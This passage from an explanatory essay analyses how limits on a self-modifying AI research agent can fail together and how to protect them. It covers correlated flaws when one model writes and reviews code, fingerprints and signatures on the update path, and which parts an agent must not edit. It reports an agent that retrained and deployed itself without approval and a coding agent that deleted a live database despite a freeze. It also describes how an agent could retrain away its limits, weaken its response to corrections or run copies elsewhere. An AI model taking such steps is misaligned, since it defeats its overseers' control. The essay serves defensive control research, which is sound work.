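The research agent's three limits are in different places, but they could still fail together. If the scheduler and the tiredness rely on the same clock, a wrong clock defeats both. If the agent moves to another machine, it leaves the timer and the scheduler behind. One administrator account might have permission to edit the scheduler, retrain the model and start it on a machine without a timer. Anyone who got hold of that account, including the agent, could defeat all three limits.

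Another common cause is a single AI model that both writes and reviews the code. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for how often a flaw gets past both steps:

escape rate = flaw rate × miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive if the reviewer tends to miss flaws in the same tasks where the writer makes them. Suppose that 90% of tasks are easy and 10% are hard. On easy tasks the writer introduces a flaw 5% of the time and the reviewer misses 5% of flaws. On hard tasks both figures are 55%. Each averages 10% overall, so independence would let a flaw through in 1% of tasks. The actual figure is

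0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 0.0325

or more than three times as many. Some tasks are hard for everybody, so this can happen with human programmers too. Ghanem expects it to be worse when one model does both jobs, because the habits that lead it to write a flaw may also make the flaw look correct.

The best evidence comes from *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), which repeated a famous 1986 experiment with AI in place of human programmers. Five coding agents, running 23 models between them, wrote the same missile-launch program in three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed a first check were then tested on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake, calculating the circle that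 passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Combining the programs still helped. When three programs voted on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and most groups of three never failed. But the groups that did fail failed on about 415 inputs on average, probably because at least two of the programs had made the same mistake. These results come from only one task, and its old specification is ambiguous in places.

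Using a reviewer from a different company may not solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models like themselves. Ghanem recommends measuring the overlap by planting flaws from another source and comparing how often the reviewer misses those with how often it misses the writer's own. In the example above, the reviewer would miss 32.5% of the writer's flaws but only 10% of planted flaws spread evenly across the tasks.

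Proof checkers and other conventional tools don't share a language model's tendencies, but none of them will catch a gap in the specification, such as a cap that covers only one chip. Seeing the AI's verdict can also make human reviewers less independent, so Ghanem suggests having them form their own view first.

Trained limits probably share weaknesses too. Dung and Mai compared seven methods of aligning AI and judged that all but one could fail if a model generalised from its training in a dangerous way. Their ratings are tentative and come from argument, not experiments. Still, tiredness and a trained willingness to accept the cap could easily fail together because, unlike a chip timer, both depend on what the model learned.

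### Who controls the update path

Anyone who controls the whole update path, from retraining a model to deploying it, can replace the weights, the scheduler and the rules about who may change them. Control of that path could therefore defeat every software limit at once. The path is also a good place for a check, because a modified model does nothing until somebody runs it. In Irregular's experiment, the agent could retrain the shared model and deploy the result without anyone else's approval.

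A company can keep a list of fingerprints of approved weights and have the runtime refuse any other file. This keeps out even slightly altered copies, which a list of banned models would not block. The check also catches accidental changes. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) describes an automatic file migration that changed a model's weights during an experiment without anyone asking for it.

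A fingerprint check doesn't detect changes stored outside the file it covers. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a method that leaves the original weights untouched and stores what the model learns as a separate addition. The original's fingerprint would still match, but the combined model can behave differently. In the worst case, its perplexity, roughly the number of likely candidates for the next word, rose from 29 to 71 on text from other subjects. A company that uses a model on someone else's servers also has to rely on the provider to report changes.

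The list needs protection too, or the agent could add its own fingerprint. People can sign each entry with a key that the agent can't reach. *Governable Individuals* (2026) adapts this to robots that keep learning, because their fingerprints would soon be out of date. The operator signs a statement of what the robot may do, and the robot can learn freely within those limits. Giving it wider authority requires a new signature and an entry in a public log.

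Two people who sign a change because of the same test report provide little more protection than one. A signature proves that somebody approved the change, but not that they understood it. *Layered Mutability* (2026) ranks weights as the hardest part of a self-modifying agent to inspect, so signers have to rely on tests.

Companies can also separate permission to train from permission to deploy. In the security analyser's design, training and testing run automatically in an isolated environment, but a person has to approve a model before it reaches users. This would have stopped Irregular's agent from installing its retrained model. But any machine that can train a model can usually run it too, so the research agent could retrain a copy so that it doesn't tire and have it do research in the training environment without deploying it. That environment therefore needs its own cap.

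If a bad change gets through, the company can restore a known version, as long as the agent can't reach the backup. With the method in *In-Cell Learning*, deleting the addition restores the original model exactly. But *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) cautions that a rollback undoes only the effects that the recovery system covers. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite a declared freeze on changes. The data survived because the platform had a snapshot, which wouldn't have helped if the agent had sent the data to a stranger.

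| What happens | Signed list of fingerprints | Separate permission to deploy | Restoring a known version |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident changes the weights file | Blocks it | Misses it | Repairs it |
| The agent retrains itself and tries to install the result | Blocks it | Blocks it | Not needed |
| An approved update weakens the tiredness | Misses it | Catches it only if the tests cover tiredness | Repairs it once somebody notices |
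| The agent rewrites its harness | Misses it | Misses it unless the rule covers the harness | Repairs it if the backup includes the harness |
| A copy runs on an outsider's machine | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Frequent updates are a further problem because each one is another chance for a test to make a mistake. If a test wrongly accepts 1% of bad edits, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 bad edits. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) divides a fixed allowance for error among all future edits. For example, the first edit might get a 2.5% chance of wrongful acceptance, the second 1.25%, and so on, keeping the total within 5%. But each edit then needs stronger evidence than the one before, and the system may end up rejecting everything.

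The tests can also be faulty. In *Infinity Machine*, a research agent that edits its own harness, two human-written checks were exploitable for a full round before anyone fixed them. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) recommends repeating the old safety checks whenever a system gains a new ability.

### Which parts should an agent be unable to edit?

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that a self-modifying agent can pass every behavioural test while becoming harder to correct. They call an agent "teachable" if it can still learn from a correction, and apply the lesson to new cases, after any series of changes it is allowed to make to itself.

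One analysis divides an agent into five parts: the ideas it can represent, its method of learning, its rule for accepting edits, its memory and its reward. According to this analysis, safety work mostly deals with reward and memory, and an agent that can change the other three parts could undermine that work. To improve at its task, an agent might discard a concept such as consent, and could then treat a correction about consent only as an odd exception. It might also give corrections less weight when it learns, or adopt a rule that rejects any edit that would make it easier to correct.

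Suppose each correction moves the research agent 10% of the remaining way towards what its operators want. After 20 corrections, it has gone 88% of the way. If the agent edits its learning method so that each correction moves it only 1%, the same 20 corrections take it 18% of the way, and its corrigibility is of little use. It might do equally good research in both cases, so ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the difference.

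Wang and colleagues offer only a small experiment as evidence. They trained a simple classifier up to a fixed limit, then continued training it past that limit. Its accuracy barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.5%. The same corrections then improved accuracy on new examples by 0.50 percentage points in the version trained only to the limit and by 0.44 in the version trained past it. That difference is much smaller than the variation between runs, and neither version changed its method of learning. The experiment illustrates the idea but doesn't show that self-modifying agents will lose teachability.

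Wang and colleagues' main proposal is to accept a self-edit only if the edited agent performs at least as well as before and responds well enough to a standard set of corrections. They stress that both tests must be outside the agent's control, since an agent that could edit them could approve any change.

Teachability conflicts with tamper resistance, because an agent with access to the training software could easily train the tiredness away if the model learns readily from any correction. The model can remain easy to retrain if control of the update path ensures that only the right people can retrain it, but that control no longer works once someone has copied the weights.

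So the agent shouldn't be able to edit its learning method, the rule for accepting edits, the tests, the signing keys, the logs, the backups or the code that enforces its cap. It can safely have more freedom with its notes and research tools. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a paper on AI in lending, freezes the weights and lets the agent edit the harness, because a person can read and reverse a harness edit. That approach wouldn't suit the research agent, because its scheduler is part of its harness.

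*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) splits the harness into a workspace that its agents may rewrite and a fixed program outside that workspace that checks whether each mathematical proof is correct. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* adds that gaining a new ability should not give an agent new authority. If the research agent writes a tool for starting machines, it should still need permission to start one.

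### Why no test works for every rewritten program

No program that operators run before installing an edited agent can correctly determine, for every possible edit, whether the agent will ever break its limits. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. The theorem applies to any question about what a program does, rather than what its code looks like, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program.

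The proof relies on Alan Turing's discovery in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually finishes. Suppose somebody had a perfect checker for whether a program ever switches off the cap. They could take any program P and write a new program that does two things:

1. It runs P in a simulation where P can't affect the cap.
2. If P finishes, it switches off the cap.

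The new program switches off the cap only if P finishes, so anyone with a perfect checker could use it on the new program to find out whether P finishes. Turing proved that no method can do this for every P, so a perfect checker can't exist.

Real computers have limited memory, so in principle a checker could examine every state a machine can be in. But a memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

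The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) recommends building AI from parts with proven properties instead of trying to check an arbitrary system afterwards. For example, one pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes because it consists of a fixed number of calculations. An agent that calls the network repeatedly might never finish, so the paper also proposes requiring every system to stop after a limited number of steps.

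A counter outside the program, such as the eight-hour timer, can enforce that requirement. Engineers don't need to understand the agent to prove that the timer will halt the processor. The proof remains valid however the agent rewrites itself, as long as the agent can't change the timer.

Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether people can check an arbitrary machine for every trait they care about, such as being moral. Even where the theorem does apply, a checker can avoid mistakes if it is allowed to answer "don't know". The operators could then refuse any edit that the checker can't approve, though they would lose some harmless improvements.

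*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies this principle to an agent's individual actions, much as Tegmark and Omohundro's proposed chips would apply it to whole programs. The agent must supply a proof that an action will respect an agreed condition, and the action runs only if a checker accepts the proof.

### Why companies want agents that improve themselves

All these checks slow down work that is becoming very valuable to AI companies. Ghanem cites a 2025 security competition in which AI systems working without people found 54 of 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, at an average cost of about $152 per task. A company whose agents can improve its own code and models at a similar price has a strong reason to let them.

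By late 2026 this was ordinary practice at Anthropic. *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that Claude models wrote 80% of the company's production code. By September the share was above 90%, according to *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (TecStudio, 2026).

Writing code is only part of developing a model. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August, up from none in February. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work. Claude was not yet fully autonomous, and Anthropic had said in June that AI could not yet design and build its own successor without people.

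In June, the company also called for a global mechanism to pause AI development. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic also planned to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors, so each has a reason to keep its safety checks minimal.

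The number of changes to review adds to the pressure. If 30,000 agents each proposed one change a day, and one person could properly review 50 a day, the company would need 600 reviewers. Ghanem expects companies to remove approval steps that slow down fast systems. Even if the steps remain, people who oversee a system that is usually right tend to stop checking carefully.

Ghanem proposes that a responsible person decide in advance which reversible actions an AI may take on its own, and that all other actions require human approval. The research agent could then change its analysis tools freely, but would need approval to change its weights, its scheduler or the list of approved models. The person setting these rules would have to consider what each permitted change could lead to. For example, a new analysis tool that keeps running overnight would extend the agent's working hours without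 changing anything that requires approval.
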